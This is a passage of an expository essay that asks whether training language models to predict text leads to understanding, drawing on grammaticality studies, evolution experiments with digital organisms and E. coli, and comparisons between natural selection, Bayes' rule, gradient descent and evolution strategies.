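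The claim about equal remoteness is wrong. *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025) points out that most language models give "Colorless green ideas" the higher probability. The claim holds only for a model that treats all unseen sequences alike, as a bare table does. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) calls the argument that modern models must fail for the same reasons as those early ones the "String Statistics Strawman". Chomsky's own sentence is no longer a good test because it is so famous that it must appear many times in the training data.

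He was right that probability and grammaticality are different. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain such cases by separating the message m from whether the writer expresses it grammatically, g:

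P(sentence) = the sum over all m and g of P(sentence | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

A grammatical sentence can be less probable than an ungrammatical one if it conveys an unlikely message. A fair test of grammar compares two sentences that convey nearly the same message and differ in one grammatical detail. Predictions about how these probabilities should behave held up on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese.

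Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, had already used a test of this kind. After "The keys to the cabinet", the verb should be "are", to agree with "keys", although the nearest noun is singular. They found that the nouns alone were enough to get about 95% of cases in Wikipedia right. On the harder cases, a recurrent network trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance. They concluded that training on next-word prediction was not enough to learn this part of grammar.

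Later models learned it from that signal. According to Millière and Buckner, many experiments now show that language models are sensitive to abstract syntactic structure. They also cite evidence that this sensitivity isn't just another shortcut. Models trained only on sentences where the subject is next to the verb still get agreement right when many words separate them, and erasing information about singular and plural from a model's internal states makes its agreement worse. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier applied to a model's internal states distinguishes grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the model's probabilities do. A classifier trained on English also works for other languages.

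This evidence refutes the claim that no statistical learner could acquire grammar from text. It also counts against a simple reading of Sutskever's argument, because the 2016 network had the same objective as its successors but learned to follow the nearest noun. It doesn't settle how children learn grammar, since they hear far fewer words than a model reads.

### Shortcuts, rare cases and wrong structures

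That network illustrates why the premise that training approaches the lowest loss is doubtful. Suppose a detective novel has 100,000 tokens and ten suspects. A model that gives each suspect equal probability has a loss of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, on the culprit's name, while a model that can identify the culprit has a loss of almost zero. Averaged over the whole book, the difference is about 0.00003 bits per token. Raising the probabilities of about 230 commas by one per cent each would reduce the loss by the same amount, and a network has many such improvements available.

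Easy improvements run out, though. Once a network predicts commas about as well as anyone could, more of the avoidable loss comes from rare and difficult words, and larger networks with more training can start to reduce it. The history of the agreement tests fits this account, but we can't determine from it, or from the average loss, how many of the rare cases any given model has learned to predict.

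A model can also name the culprit without following the clues. In many mysteries the culprit is someone the plot seemed to have cleared, and reviews give away the endings of famous novels. Learning either kind of information lowers the loss. A model can use such shortcuts alongside deeper mechanisms, so finding that it uses a world model for one task doesn't show that it uses one for another.

The premise about what the lowest loss requires also needs a qualification, because infinitely many hidden structures can generate exactly the same data, as Shai and colleagues (2024) acknowledge. They reply that every source has a smallest adequate description and that we should expect networks to learn it. But that description only has to distinguish pasts that lead to different future text. With enough circles upon circles, Ptolemy's system could fit any record of where the planets appear in the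 sky, even though its arrangement of the planets is wrong. Training a network on such a record would not favor Kepler's ellipses unless they were easier for the network to learn. Researchers have since found networks that predict well with a wrong model.

Sutskever's premises therefore support a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. Training a network to predict text rewards it for modelling whatever affects the text, and the reward is greater for things that affect the text more often. The network may learn an accurate model of these things, a rough one or a shortcut.

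### Whether text is the right thing to predict

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks that even excellent prediction of text would leave out most of the physical world. He debated this with Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, in Pioneer Works' *Deep Thoughts of Artificial Minds*. The Decoder reported that LeCun accepted that predicting tokens works for language, where a model can assign a probability to every entry in a finite vocabulary. A model can't do this for video, because the next second could unfold in endlessly many ways that differ in details like the movement of leaves. He said that two decades of attempts to predict video pixel by pixel had failed.

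LeCun also compared how much data models and children learn from. A large model may train on 30 trillion words, which would take a person half a million years to read. A four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes, around 10¹⁴ bytes. Children learn within months that objects fall and that hidden objects still exist, while LeCun noted that no robot could clear a dinner table. However, raw bytes are a poor measure of information, because what a child sees changes little from one moment to the next and most of those bytes are redundant. The comparison still shows that children and language models learn from very different evidence.

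LeCun's alternative, called JEPA, also makes predictions, but it predicts an abstract description of what will happen next and ignores details that nobody could foresee. He left Meta to pursue this approach and is now executive chairman of the start-up AMI Labs. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he said that choosing actions with a system that can't predict their consequences is potentially dangerous.

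Text-only models can learn which colours are alike. From this, Sutskever inferred in 2023 that visual information slowly leaks into text, and he thought enough words could make up for missing images. This is plausible for colours, which people often compare in writing, but less so for how hard to grip a wet glass, which people know but rarely describe.

Adam Brown replied that language models have already gone well beyond what their training task seems to require. They solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and researchers have found circuits for mathematics inside them that nobody programmed. He saw no sign that more data and computing power would stop helping. But a mathematics problem can be stated completely in words, so his best evidence comes from the area where LeCun had already accepted that token prediction works. It counts against the idea that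 predicting text yields only superficial patterns, but it is weak evidence about physical tasks such as clearing a dinner table. Brown also argued more generally from evolution, in which a rule as simple as leaving more offspring has produced complex organisms, including humans.

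## How mutation and selection produce complex features

Brown's example of evolution is the best-studied case of a simple process with complex results. Evolution by natural selection requires variation, inheritance and selection. Individuals vary, and mutations, which are errors in copying genetic material, keep adding new differences. Through inheritance, offspring resemble their parents. Selection occurs when some inherited differences affect an individual's fitness, which is the number of offspring it leaves. Daniel Dennett argued that evolution will occur wherever these conditions hold, even outside living things.

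Mutations are random in a particular sense. Some are far more common than others, but a mutation doesn't become more likely because the organism would benefit from it. Selection isn't random in this sense, and its effect on a large population is simple arithmetic:

new share of a type = old share × (fitness of the type ÷ mean fitness of the population)

In the discrete replicator equation, each type's share of the population is multiplied every generation by its fitness divided by the mean fitness. Suppose that 1% of the bacteria in a population leave 1.1 offspring for every 1 that the others leave. The mean fitness is 0.01 × 1.1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.001, so the share of the faster type rises from 1% to 0.01 × 1.1 ÷ 1.001, or 1.099%. This change is small, but the ratio of the faster type to the others grows by 10% every generation. The faster type makes up more than half of the population after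 49 generations and 99.3% after 100.

The equation has the same form as Bayes' rule for updating beliefs, with fitness in place of the probability of what was observed. In both, a share that starts at zero stays at zero, so selection can only change the proportions of types that already exist. New types must come from mutation, and most mutations are useless or harmful.

### One lucky step or many small ones

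In 1986 the biologist Richard Dawkins used a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, to illustrate how mutation and selection work together. The line has 28 characters, including spaces. With 26 letters and a space to choose from, there are 27²⁸, or about 10⁴⁰, strings of that length. A computer that typed 28 random characters and started over after every failure would need far longer than the age of the universe to produce the line.

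Dawkins then wrote a different program that started from a random string, made many copies with occasional errors, kept the copy that most resembled the line, and made copies of that one. In three runs it reached the line in 43, 64 and 41 generations. In this process, called cumulative selection, each round selects among random variants of the previous round's survivors.

A simpler version makes it easier to calculate the saving. Suppose the program changes one random character at a time and keeps the change only if it produces another match. When k characters are wrong, a change has a chance of k/28 of hitting one of them, and then a chance of 1/26 of putting in the right character. The average wait for an improvement is therefore 728/k attempts. Starting with every character wrong, the program needs on average

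728 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/28) ≈ 2,900 attempts

instead of 10⁴⁰. The changes are still random, but the program gives credit for partial success, as a network's loss does, and it keeps what it has gained. If it gave credit only for the complete line, it would do about as badly as random typing.

In 1998, Werner Gitt and Carl Wieland objected in a creationist magazine that an intelligent being had chosen the target sentence. TalkOrigins' *Claim CF011.1* replies that Dawkins was demonstrating selection, not evolution as a whole. Dawkins had already admitted that the program was misleading in this respect, because evolution has no distant target and selection depends only on what helps organisms survive and reproduce now. The objection doesn't affect the comparison between 2,900 and 10⁴⁰. But the program can't show that cumulative selection would produce anything complex that nobody had specified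 beforehand.

The program also makes the task easy by counting each correct letter separately, whereas the parts of an eye are useful largely because of how they work together. Barton and Zuidema (2003), in *Evolution*, describe this difficulty using an adaptive landscape, in which height represents fitness. Natural selection can find a complex feature efficiently if a path leads uphill all the way to it. A better test would use a feature with many interdependent parts and see whether a population could find such a path.

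### Digital organisms

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) ran this kind of test on digital organisms, which are short computer programs that copy themselves. An organism's genome is a loop of instructions, drawn from 26 kinds, that a simulated processor executes in order. Copying errors sometimes change, add or remove an instruction in the offspring. Each population started with 3,600 identical organisms, whose genomes had 15 instructions that did the copying and 35 that did nothing. Space was limited, so each new organism replaced an existing one, and the organisms that copied themselves fastest tended to leave the most descendants.

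By computing any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 binary digits, an organism could gain extra processing time and so copy itself faster. The hardest function was EQU, which outputs 1 where two strings agree and 0 where they differ, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. The only logic instruction available was NAND, which outputs 0 where both digits are 1 and outputs 1 everywhere else. Computing EQU takes at least five NAND operations, plus instructions to store and move the intermediate results. The shortest program the researchers could write for EQU had 19 instructions.

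Performing each of the two simplest functions doubled the processing time an organism received, and performing EQU multiplied it by 32. The researchers didn't specify a program for the organisms to match. They rewarded only correct output, and an output with 31 of the 32 digits right earned nothing.

EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations where other functions also earned rewards, but in none of the 50 where only EQU did. The EQU-only populations went through more genomes, an average of 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million. Both numbers are tiny fractions of the 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible genomes with 50 instructions, so blind search had almost no chance of finding EQU.

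The simpler functions helped because EQU could reuse their parts. In the population that the researchers studied most closely, the first organism to compute EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed that ability. Twenty-two of those 35 were also necessary for simpler functions. The organism differed from its parent by a single mutation, which produced EQU only because earlier mutations had already put almost everything else in place.

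No particular simpler function was necessary for EQU to evolve. When the researchers withheld the reward for one or two of these functions at a time, in all 36 possible ways, EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations, and at least once under each arrangement. The routes to EQU also varied in length, from 51 to 721 steps, counting only the generations in which an offspring differed from its parent.

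Some lineages went through harmful mutations on the way to EQU. In the closely studied population, 45 of the 111 steps to EQU raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. Step 110 destroyed the ability to compute NAND and cut fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had that genome, but the next step produced EQU. When the researchers reversed step 110 in the new organism, it could no longer compute EQU. In three of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended in this way on a mutation that had been harmful when it appeared. *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (2013) later found that digital populations reached lower fitness when the experimenters blocked all harmful mutations.

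Barton and Zuidema point out that such detours are much less likely in most real organisms. If a harmful mutation arises at rate μ₁ and lowers fitness by a fraction s, it lasts for about 1/s generations. A second mutation, which arises at rate μ₂, has to occur within that time to turn the loss into a gain, so useful pairs arise at a rate of about μ₁μ₂/s. In the digital organisms, a particular substitution happened about once in 10,000 copies. With s = 0.5, a particular pair would arise about once in 50 million births, which is roughly the number of births in one run. If both rates were one in a billion, as they might be in bacteria, the pair would arise about once in 5 × 10¹⁷ births.

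Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding steps towards EQU. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps, and that EQU never evolved without them. This is a good answer as far as the theory is concerned, but the researchers also made the rewards rise with difficulty, and a natural environment may not do the same.

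Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, removed the extra reward for harder functions, though organisms still had to compute some function to obtain resources. Half of the populations also had parasites, programs that could infect any host that shared a function with them and take 80% of its processing time. EQU evolved in 17 of 50 host populations with parasites and in none of 50 without them. A host could escape infection by switching to a function that the parasites couldn't compute. Many parasites could still infect earlier kinds of host, so returning to an old function helped little, and the remaining functions were mostly harder. The researchers still chose the set of functions, but the parasites created the pressure towards the harder ones.

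### Bacteria that feed on citrate

Living organisms evolve too slowly for most experiments of this kind, but bacteria are an exception. In 1988, Richard Lenski started 12 separate populations of *E. coli* bacteria. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to a flask of fresh food, as Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025) explains. The bacteria then multiply about a hundredfold, which takes between six and seven generations. The researchers also freeze samples regularly, so they can revive bacteria from earlier stages and let them evolve again.

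The bacteria live on glucose. The flasks also contain about twelve times as much citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, bacteria in one flask began to feed on the citrate. Their descendants became so numerous that the flask looked cloudier.

Blount, Barrick and colleagues found the mutation responsible, as reported in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (2012). *E. coli* already has a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene is inactive when oxygen is present. A mutation duplicated a stretch of DNA containing this gene, and one copy ended up controlled by a promoter (a stretch of DNA that switches genes on) that is active when oxygen is present. The researchers built the same arrangement into a bacterium from that population that still couldn't use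 citrate. The bacterium could then use citrate, but so poorly that it had only a 1% advantage over its unmodified relatives. Later bacteria had up to nine copies of the duplicated stretch and grew much better on citrate.

Earlier mutations seem to have made citrate use more likely to evolve. When researchers let 270 bacterial samples from different stages evolve again, only 13 produced citrate users, and all 13 came from generation 20,000 or later. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, found that this potential did not build up steadily. The new arrangement gave even the original ancestor an advantage of about 1%, though this was close to the smallest difference they could detect. But other mutations at that stage improved growth on glucose by much more, and bacteria carrying them would have driven early citrate users extinct. The arrangement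 was harmful in 11 of 23 later strains from the population, and in five of those 11 it cut fitness by more than a fifth. Citrate use became likely to last only after further mutations had removed this harm and competition from other improvements had slowed.

In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) deny that citrate use depended on rare earlier mutations. When researchers gave a different strain of *E. coli* only citrate as food, citrate users appeared within 12 to 100 generations through the same kind of duplication. Lenski's strain must export a substance in exchange for citrate, and a broken gene prevents it from recovering that substance, so it needed a second mutation to use citrate fully. Minnich and Hovde estimate the chance of getting both mutations at about 10⁻¹⁴, and note that about 10¹⁴ cells had lived by the time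 citrate use was established.

Their results show that the duplication arises easily when the environment strongly favours it. The estimate is less convincing, because multiplying the two chances treats the mutations as a single chance event. In the flask, weak citrate users survived for roughly a thousand generations before their descendants could use citrate fully. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* reports that an earlier mutation in another gene helped save them from extinction, then became harmful once citrate use had improved. So that population's history did matter, even if other strains have a shorter route to using citrate.

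None of the other 11 populations had evolved citrate use by 80,000 generations. Barrick (2025), in *Return of the coli*, reports that the experiment resumed at 82,000 generations in September 2025. Citrate use is a modest example of complexity, since it came from rearranging an existing gene and promoter. But EQU also arose largely from parts that had evolved for other purposes.

### When complexity stays out of reach

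Brown is right that a simple rule can have complex results, but the rule alone doesn't guarantee them. In all of the digital populations, organisms that copied themselves faster left more descendants, yet EQU evolved in nearly half of the populations given one set of rewards and in none of those given another. Complexity also depends on useful intermediate steps, a way to keep gains, enough trials and an environment that favours more than the simplest way of living.

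Without useful intermediate steps, a population has to find the whole feature at once, as when only EQU earned a reward. Each step also has to be useful to the organisms in which it occurs. In the strains where weak citrate use was harmful, selection would have removed it, however valuable full citrate use might have been later.

Retention fails when copying is too inaccurate. Sniegowski (2017) considers an infinite asexual population in which no mutations are beneficial and each offspring receives an average of U new harmful ones. Mean fitness then settles at e⁻ᵁ times the fitness of an individual with no harmful mutations. A bacterium leaves at most two offspring when it divides, so once U exceeds about 0.69, the average falls below one and the population dies out. In smaller asexual populations, fitness can decline even when copying is more accurate. If the individuals with the fewest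 harmful mutations happen to die without offspring, the population has no reliable way to recover their genomes. A large population or a supply of beneficial mutations can slow or stop this process, which is called Muller's ratchet.

The number of trials needed depends on how rare the next step is. Blount and colleagues report that the ancestral bacteria produced citrate users at a rate below 3.6 × 10⁻¹³ per cell per generation, or less than one in 2.8 trillion. At a rate that low, a population of 3,600, like the digital ones, would take more than 750 million generations on average to produce one.

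Selection may do little to increase complexity in a uniform environment. Zaman and colleagues found that complexity rose slowly and only slightly without parasites. Their organisms started with the simplest function that would keep them alive, so random changes could make them more complex but not less. Hosts evolved more complex functions when the parasites evolved along with them than when the researchers froze the mix of parasites halfway through. When the researchers kept only one host and one parasite at each stage, which removed the threat from older parasites, the hosts became no more complex than those without parasites.

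*Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* describes a similar contrast in RNA molecules that replicate in the laboratory. In an earlier experiment, where the molecules seldom met parasitic RNAs, they evolved in one direction and their evolution soon slowed. When they met parasites often, they kept evolving and split into separate branches, and new kinds of parasite evolved with them.

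## How far training a model resembles natural selection

Natural selection favours only what leaves more offspring, yet it has produced animals that do mathematics. By the same reasoning, a network trained only to predict tokens might come to do more than that. This argument is usually a reply to the claim that a language model is "just a next-token predictor". Its strength depends partly on how closely training resembles selection.

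### Levels of optimisation

Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, in Astral Codex Ten, compares the training of a language model to the nested processes that made the human mind. Evolution shaped the genome for survival and reproduction. The genome can't store a native language or a mother's face, so it builds a brain that can learn them. Alexander considers the brain's most powerful learning method to be predictive coding, in which the brain keeps predicting what the senses will register next and adjusts its connections when it is wrong. In his comparison, the AI company corresponds to evolution, and next-token prediction corresponds to predictive coding.

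On this view, "next-token predictor" describes the process that shaped a model, not the steps the model takes to produce an answer. Evolution similarly shaped human brains by selecting for reproduction, but people doing sums aren't thinking about sex, and a monk can use such a brain to take a vow of celibacy. Alexander cites a study of how Anthropic's Claude determines where to break a line, which found an intricate geometrical calculation rather than the list of likely tokens one might have expected.

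Evolution rewards only one thing, yet it has produced organisms that can do many other things. This is a counterexample to a common argument that a language model can only predict tokens because training rewarded it only for that. The argument assumes that a process which rewards only one thing always produces something that can do only that thing. One counterexample is enough to refute that assumption, however much evolution and training differ in other ways.

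Showing that language models understand the questions they answer would require a closer analogy. Alexander admits that comparing reproduction with token prediction is "slightly off", because it pairs the process that shaped humans with the process that runs inside models. The brain's prediction of its own sensations is a better match for token prediction. But the argument then depends on predictive coding, a theory much less well established than evolution.

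### Play-Doh, genes and tokens

The philosophers Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) reach a similar conclusion without any theory of the brain. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, they argue that a new use changes a thing's function only if people also develop the thing for that use. Play-Doh was originally a wallpaper cleaner, but it became a toy after children began to play with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds. WD-40 was designed to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but as far as the philosophers can tell, the company never reworked the basic product for that purpose, so they say it is still just a water displacer. Post-training develops a model for answering questions, so the model's function has changed, as Play-Doh's did.

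By this standard, answering questions is not a base model's purpose. People can get answers out of it, but its makers optimised it only for prediction. On this argument, then, the sceptic is right about base models. The argument also concerns an assistant's purpose, and a machine can have the purpose of answering questions without understanding them.

Grzankowski and colleagues also ask why anyone who wants the most basic description of a model would stop at predicting tokens, since the network is only multiplying and adding numbers. The arithmetic description is true but explains very little. Neither it nor the fact that the model predicts tokens explains why a model trained on baseball can name the pitchers of the 1970s but can't say how to whisk an egg.

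Grzankowski and colleagues compare the "just next token" view to the gene's-eye view of evolution, which Richard Dawkins made popular and which treats genes as the only units of selection. Some genetic elements spread by making extra copies of themselves while disrupting the genome that carries them. To describe this conflict, biologists have to consider selection on the genome as well as on the element. The philosopher David Hull distinguished replicators, the units that get copied, from interactors, such as organisms, whose success in the world determines which replicators spread. In Grzankowski and colleagues' analogy, tokens are like genes, and sentences and answers are like organisms, so explaining how a model assembles an answer token by token leaves out the organisation that makes it an answer.

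Reinforcement learning resembles natural selection more closely than next-token training does. An organism lives or dies as a whole, which affects all its genes together. In next-token training, the loss scores each token separately, given the real text before it, so no complete answer succeeds or fails. Complete answers do succeed or fail in reinforcement learning, which has been likened to selection. In a simple model of it, a learner tries responses at random and gives more weight to those that succeed, much as successful types become more common in a population.

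### The redescription fallacy

The inference from "trained to predict tokens" to "only predicts tokens", which Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, makes two mistakes. It treats a model's training objective as a complete description of what the model does, and it ignores post-training, which optimises the model for other functions. The first mistake matters more here because pointing it out also defends base models, which have had no post-training.

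Lin adds that a model is usually one part of a larger system. GeneGPT, which connected a language model to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The model still only predicted tokens, but some of those tokens were database queries. The databases supplied many of the facts, so the score reflects the whole system more than the model's own knowledge.

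In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan calls it "an engineering fact" that next-token prediction is what a language model does. He finds it noteworthy that this is enough to solve reasoning problems the model hasn't seen before. He doesn't think fine-tuning changes much. For example, a base model might be equally likely to continue "Boris Frump is a", about an invented politician, with high praise or a crude insult. After training on raters' preferences, it might continue with "well-known politician". In Shanahan's view, the result is still a model of the distribution of words in human language, only slightly skewed.

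Shanahan then imagines training a model from scratch using only human raters. At first they see random tokens, and they reward the occasional fragment such as "the cat". The model progresses to phrases, then sentences, and after an extremely long time it can do what an ordinary language model does. This is cumulative selection applied to text. He concludes that the finished product matters more than the process that made it.

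Alexander could agree with that, and the two views are closer than they seem. Shanahan doesn't claim that the product is simple, and calls the distribution it models "unimaginably complex". "Predicts the next token" describes a model's output, and the fallacy is to treat it as a description of the calculation behind that output. Similarly, knowing that a watch tells the time doesn't tell you whether it has a spring or a battery. Shanahan's phrase "slightly skewed" is more plausible for training on raters' preferences than for training with automatic checks, which can reward solutions that no human has written.

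### Selection and Bayes' rule

The replicator equation matches Bayes' rule term by term, which is easiest to see with the mean fitness written out as a sum:

new share of type i = (share of i × fitness of i) ÷ (the sum over all types j of share of j × fitness of j)

*A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) treats a type's share as the probability that a randomly chosen individual belongs to it. If we also replace the types with hypotheses, and each type's fitness with the probability that a hypothesis gives to the evidence E, we get Bayes' rule:

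new P(Hᵢ) = P(Hᵢ) × P(E | Hᵢ) ÷ (the sum over all j of P(Hⱼ) × P(E | Hⱼ))

This also connects selection with the loss. Suppose the types are rival predictors of a text, and each one's fitness is the probability it gave to the token that came next. After n tokens, a predictor's share is proportional to its starting share times the product of those n probabilities. That product equals e^(−nL), where L is the predictor's average loss per token. If one predictor has an average loss of 2.0 and another has 2.1, the ratio of the first one's share to the second's grows by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, over 100 tokens. Selection would soon leave almost nothing but the best predictors. Cosma Shalizi's *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) describes Bayesian updating as selection without variation in a changing environment.

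*Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference* (Campbell, 2016) goes beyond the shared equation and concludes that natural selection is a process of inference that accumulates knowledge, but the equation alone doesn't establish this. If a family has several savings accounts, each account's share of the total changes by the same formula, with interest in place of fitness, yet this process isn't an inference about which bank pays best. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) cites Shalizi's own warning that Bayesian updating follows the replicator equation, not the reverse.

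In natural selection, a type's fitness may depend on how common the other types are, as when a rare form does well because predators aren't looking for it. But the probability of the evidence under a hypothesis doesn't depend on how much anyone believes the other hypotheses, so *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) treats Bayesian inference as a special case of the replicator equation. Bayes' rule also matches the equation only without mutation and in infinite populations, so the match covers only selection among types that already exist. Gradient descent moves a single network to weights that nobody listed in advance, so Bayes' rule alone doesn't link it to evolution.

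### Random mutations as a noisy gradient

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) draws a closer link by analysing a simple form of mutation. The procedure changes every weight of a network by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. It keeps the new weights if the loss doesn't rise and otherwise restores the old ones.

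When the changes are small enough, the loss near the current weights is almost a uniform slope. Half of the mutations then lead uphill, and the procedure discards them. The other half lead downhill, by an average distance of about 0.8σ, which makes 0.4σ per attempt if we count the discarded ones. In every direction across the slope, the mutations are as likely to go one way as the other, so they cancel out on average. What remains is a step straight down the slope:

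average change per attempt = −(σ ÷ √(2π)) × (gradient ÷ length of the gradient)

Whitelam and colleagues proved that the procedure is equivalent to this form of gradient descent plus random noise. In a second version, a mutation that raises the loss by ΔU is accepted with probability e^(−βΔU), so a larger β makes acceptance less likely. The average step is then −(βσ²/2) × gradient, which is ordinary gradient descent.

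The equivalence is exact only as the size of the mutations approaches zero, and only if the loss is a fixed function of the weights. The researchers tested the equivalence by training networks to reproduce a sine wave. With 90 weights, the average of 1,000 mutating networks stayed close to the path of gradient descent. For a deeper network with 7,489 weights, averaging 100 was enough. But under the more lenient rule, individual runs were so noisy that they looked little like gradient descent.

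A single network whose mutations are kept or rejected is enough for the proof, with no population required. The procedure is therefore more like the one-letter-at-a-time version of Dawkins's *Hamlet* program than like bacteria in a flask. Whitelam and colleagues note that more elaborate schemes, such as populations of communicating networks, don't correspond to simple gradient descent.

Random mutation and gradient descent can move the weights in the same direction on average and still differ enormously in how long they take. In the network with 7,489 weights, a typical mutation covers a distance of about 87σ, and less than 1% of an accepted mutation's movement is downhill. With 379 billion weights, as in the largest K2-Horizon model, the figure would be about one part in 770,000. A gradient gives the downhill direction for every weight at once, using only a few times the computation needed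 to run the network.

### Evolution strategies

Engineers have trained language models by random variation. The method, called evolution strategies, makes many copies of a model, adds different random noise to the weights of each, and scores the copies. It then averages the noise, counting the noise from high-scoring copies more heavily, and adds a little of this average to the original weights. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes this as approximating a gradient without computing one.

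In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used an evolution strategy to fine-tune all the weights of models with up to 8 billion weights, with only 30 copies of the model at each step. The task was to combine given numbers into a target, for example to make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 (one possible answer is 100 × (6 + 3) + 50). A model with 7 billion weights went from 31.2% correct to 66.8%, while the best of the standard reinforcement learning runs reached 55.1%. A model with half a billion weights reached 14.4%, compared with at most 0.5% for the standard methods.

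Starting from random weights is much harder. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, trained a small network from scratch to predict the next character of a text. The network reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte using 1,048,576 variants at each step, compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained by gradient descent on batches of the same size. Random variation and scoring can therefore produce a next-character predictor without computing gradients. The comparison doesn't show that the evolutionary method is better, because the two networks had different designs, and the evolutionary method took about 180 times as much computing time.

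It is surprising that 30 copies are enough for a large model, because a random direction in a space with billions of dimensions is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to any useful one. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues for this reason that applying evolution strategies directly to large language models is ineffective and unstable. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, offer an explanation of why it can work anyway. They found that many small changes to a large pretrained model improve it on a particular task, and that such changes become more common as models grow. They tried thousands of random changes, kept the 50 best versions and had them vote on each answer. This did about as well as standard post-training, although some of the gain came from better formatting.

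Chance also makes some random changes look better than they are. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search on 18 models with school mathematics problems, trying 300 random changes and keeping the 20 best. On new problems, only 12 of the models showed real improvements, and on average only a fifth of the selected versions still beat the original.

Gan and Isola also found that guessing has almost no chance of working before pretraining, when good solutions are very rare. In their experiments, blind variation could adapt a network after gradient descent had done the harder work of pretraining it, whereas evolution had nothing like a pretrained model to start from.

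The method isn't always selection in the biological sense either. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on small Sudoku puzzles and found that it kept improving even when all 30 of its altered copies were worse than it was. A biological population would gain nothing from mutants that were all less fit than their parents. Suppose the original model scores 70 and two copies with opposite changes score 52 and 48. Changing the weights that much lowers both scores by 20 points, while the direction of the change raises one score by 2 points and lowers the other by 2. The effect of direction shrinks in proportion to the size of the change, but the shared loss shrinks with its square. A change one-twentieth as large in the better direction therefore gains 0.1 points and loses 0.05, so the model improves. The researchers also found that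 averaging over many copies, which cancels much of the noise, worked better than following the best copy alone.

### What evolution couldn't copy

Even so, gradient descent and natural selection both make small changes that build on earlier gains, and neither needs a designer who knows what the result should look like. Next-token training also gives credit for partial success, unlike the digital experiments that rewarded only the hardest function. Reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer is closer to those experiments.

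Ordinary training, however, doesn't have a reproducing population. It usually adjusts a single set of weights, which has no offspring and doesn't compete with other sets. The training text also doesn't change in response to the network, whereas the digital parasites changed in response to their hosts.

The data is the most important difference for the question of understanding. Evolution had no finished eyes or brains to imitate. A language model trains on a vast amount of text by people who understood what they were writing about, so its good answers may come from copying their understanding. Millière and Buckner point out that researchers can often trace an ability back to the training data after the fact. For example, a model's ability to suggest plausible chess moves isn't very mysterious if its training data included thousands of games.

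Copying can mean several things, though. A model doesn't have enough storage to memorise all its answers, and Lin describes most outputs as recombinations of patterns from many sources. A model might also have copied a method, such as long division, from textbooks. Children learn long division that way too, and nobody concludes that they don't understand it. Copying is an alternative to understanding only if the model has copied answers, or the look of answers, without the method that produces them.

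One way to rule out copying is to train without human examples. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing only against itself. It isn't a language model, but it supports the general point that a simple objective can lead to sophisticated skill. Another way is to look for results that nobody had before. In AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes solutions and an evolutionary search keeps the ones that score well. On 67 mathematical problems, it matched the best known solutions in most cases and improved on several. AlphaEvolve is much closer to natural selection than ordinary training is, except that the language model's proposals are far from random. Lin attributes the novelty in such cases to the search and its checks as well as to the model, so these results don't show what the model could do alone.

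### Competence without comprehension

The analogy with evolution can also support the sceptic. Daniel Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for what natural selection often produces, and also applied it to computers. He compared Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona with a termite mound that closely resembles it. Gaudí had plans and could give reasons for them. There are also good reasons for the mound's shape, and they explain why termites that build this way have survived, but the termites don't know them.

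Like termites, most of evolution's products do things without understanding why their methods work. Bacteria find food and spiders build webs this way, and only one living species proves theorems. Someone who knew only that a process like selection had produced a capable system would have no reason to expect it to understand what it was doing. A defender of language models can reply that they do mathematics, and that the only animals who do mathematics understand it. But humans didn't learn mathematics by training on trillions of tokens of other people's work, so a sceptic can attribute the models' performance to copying.

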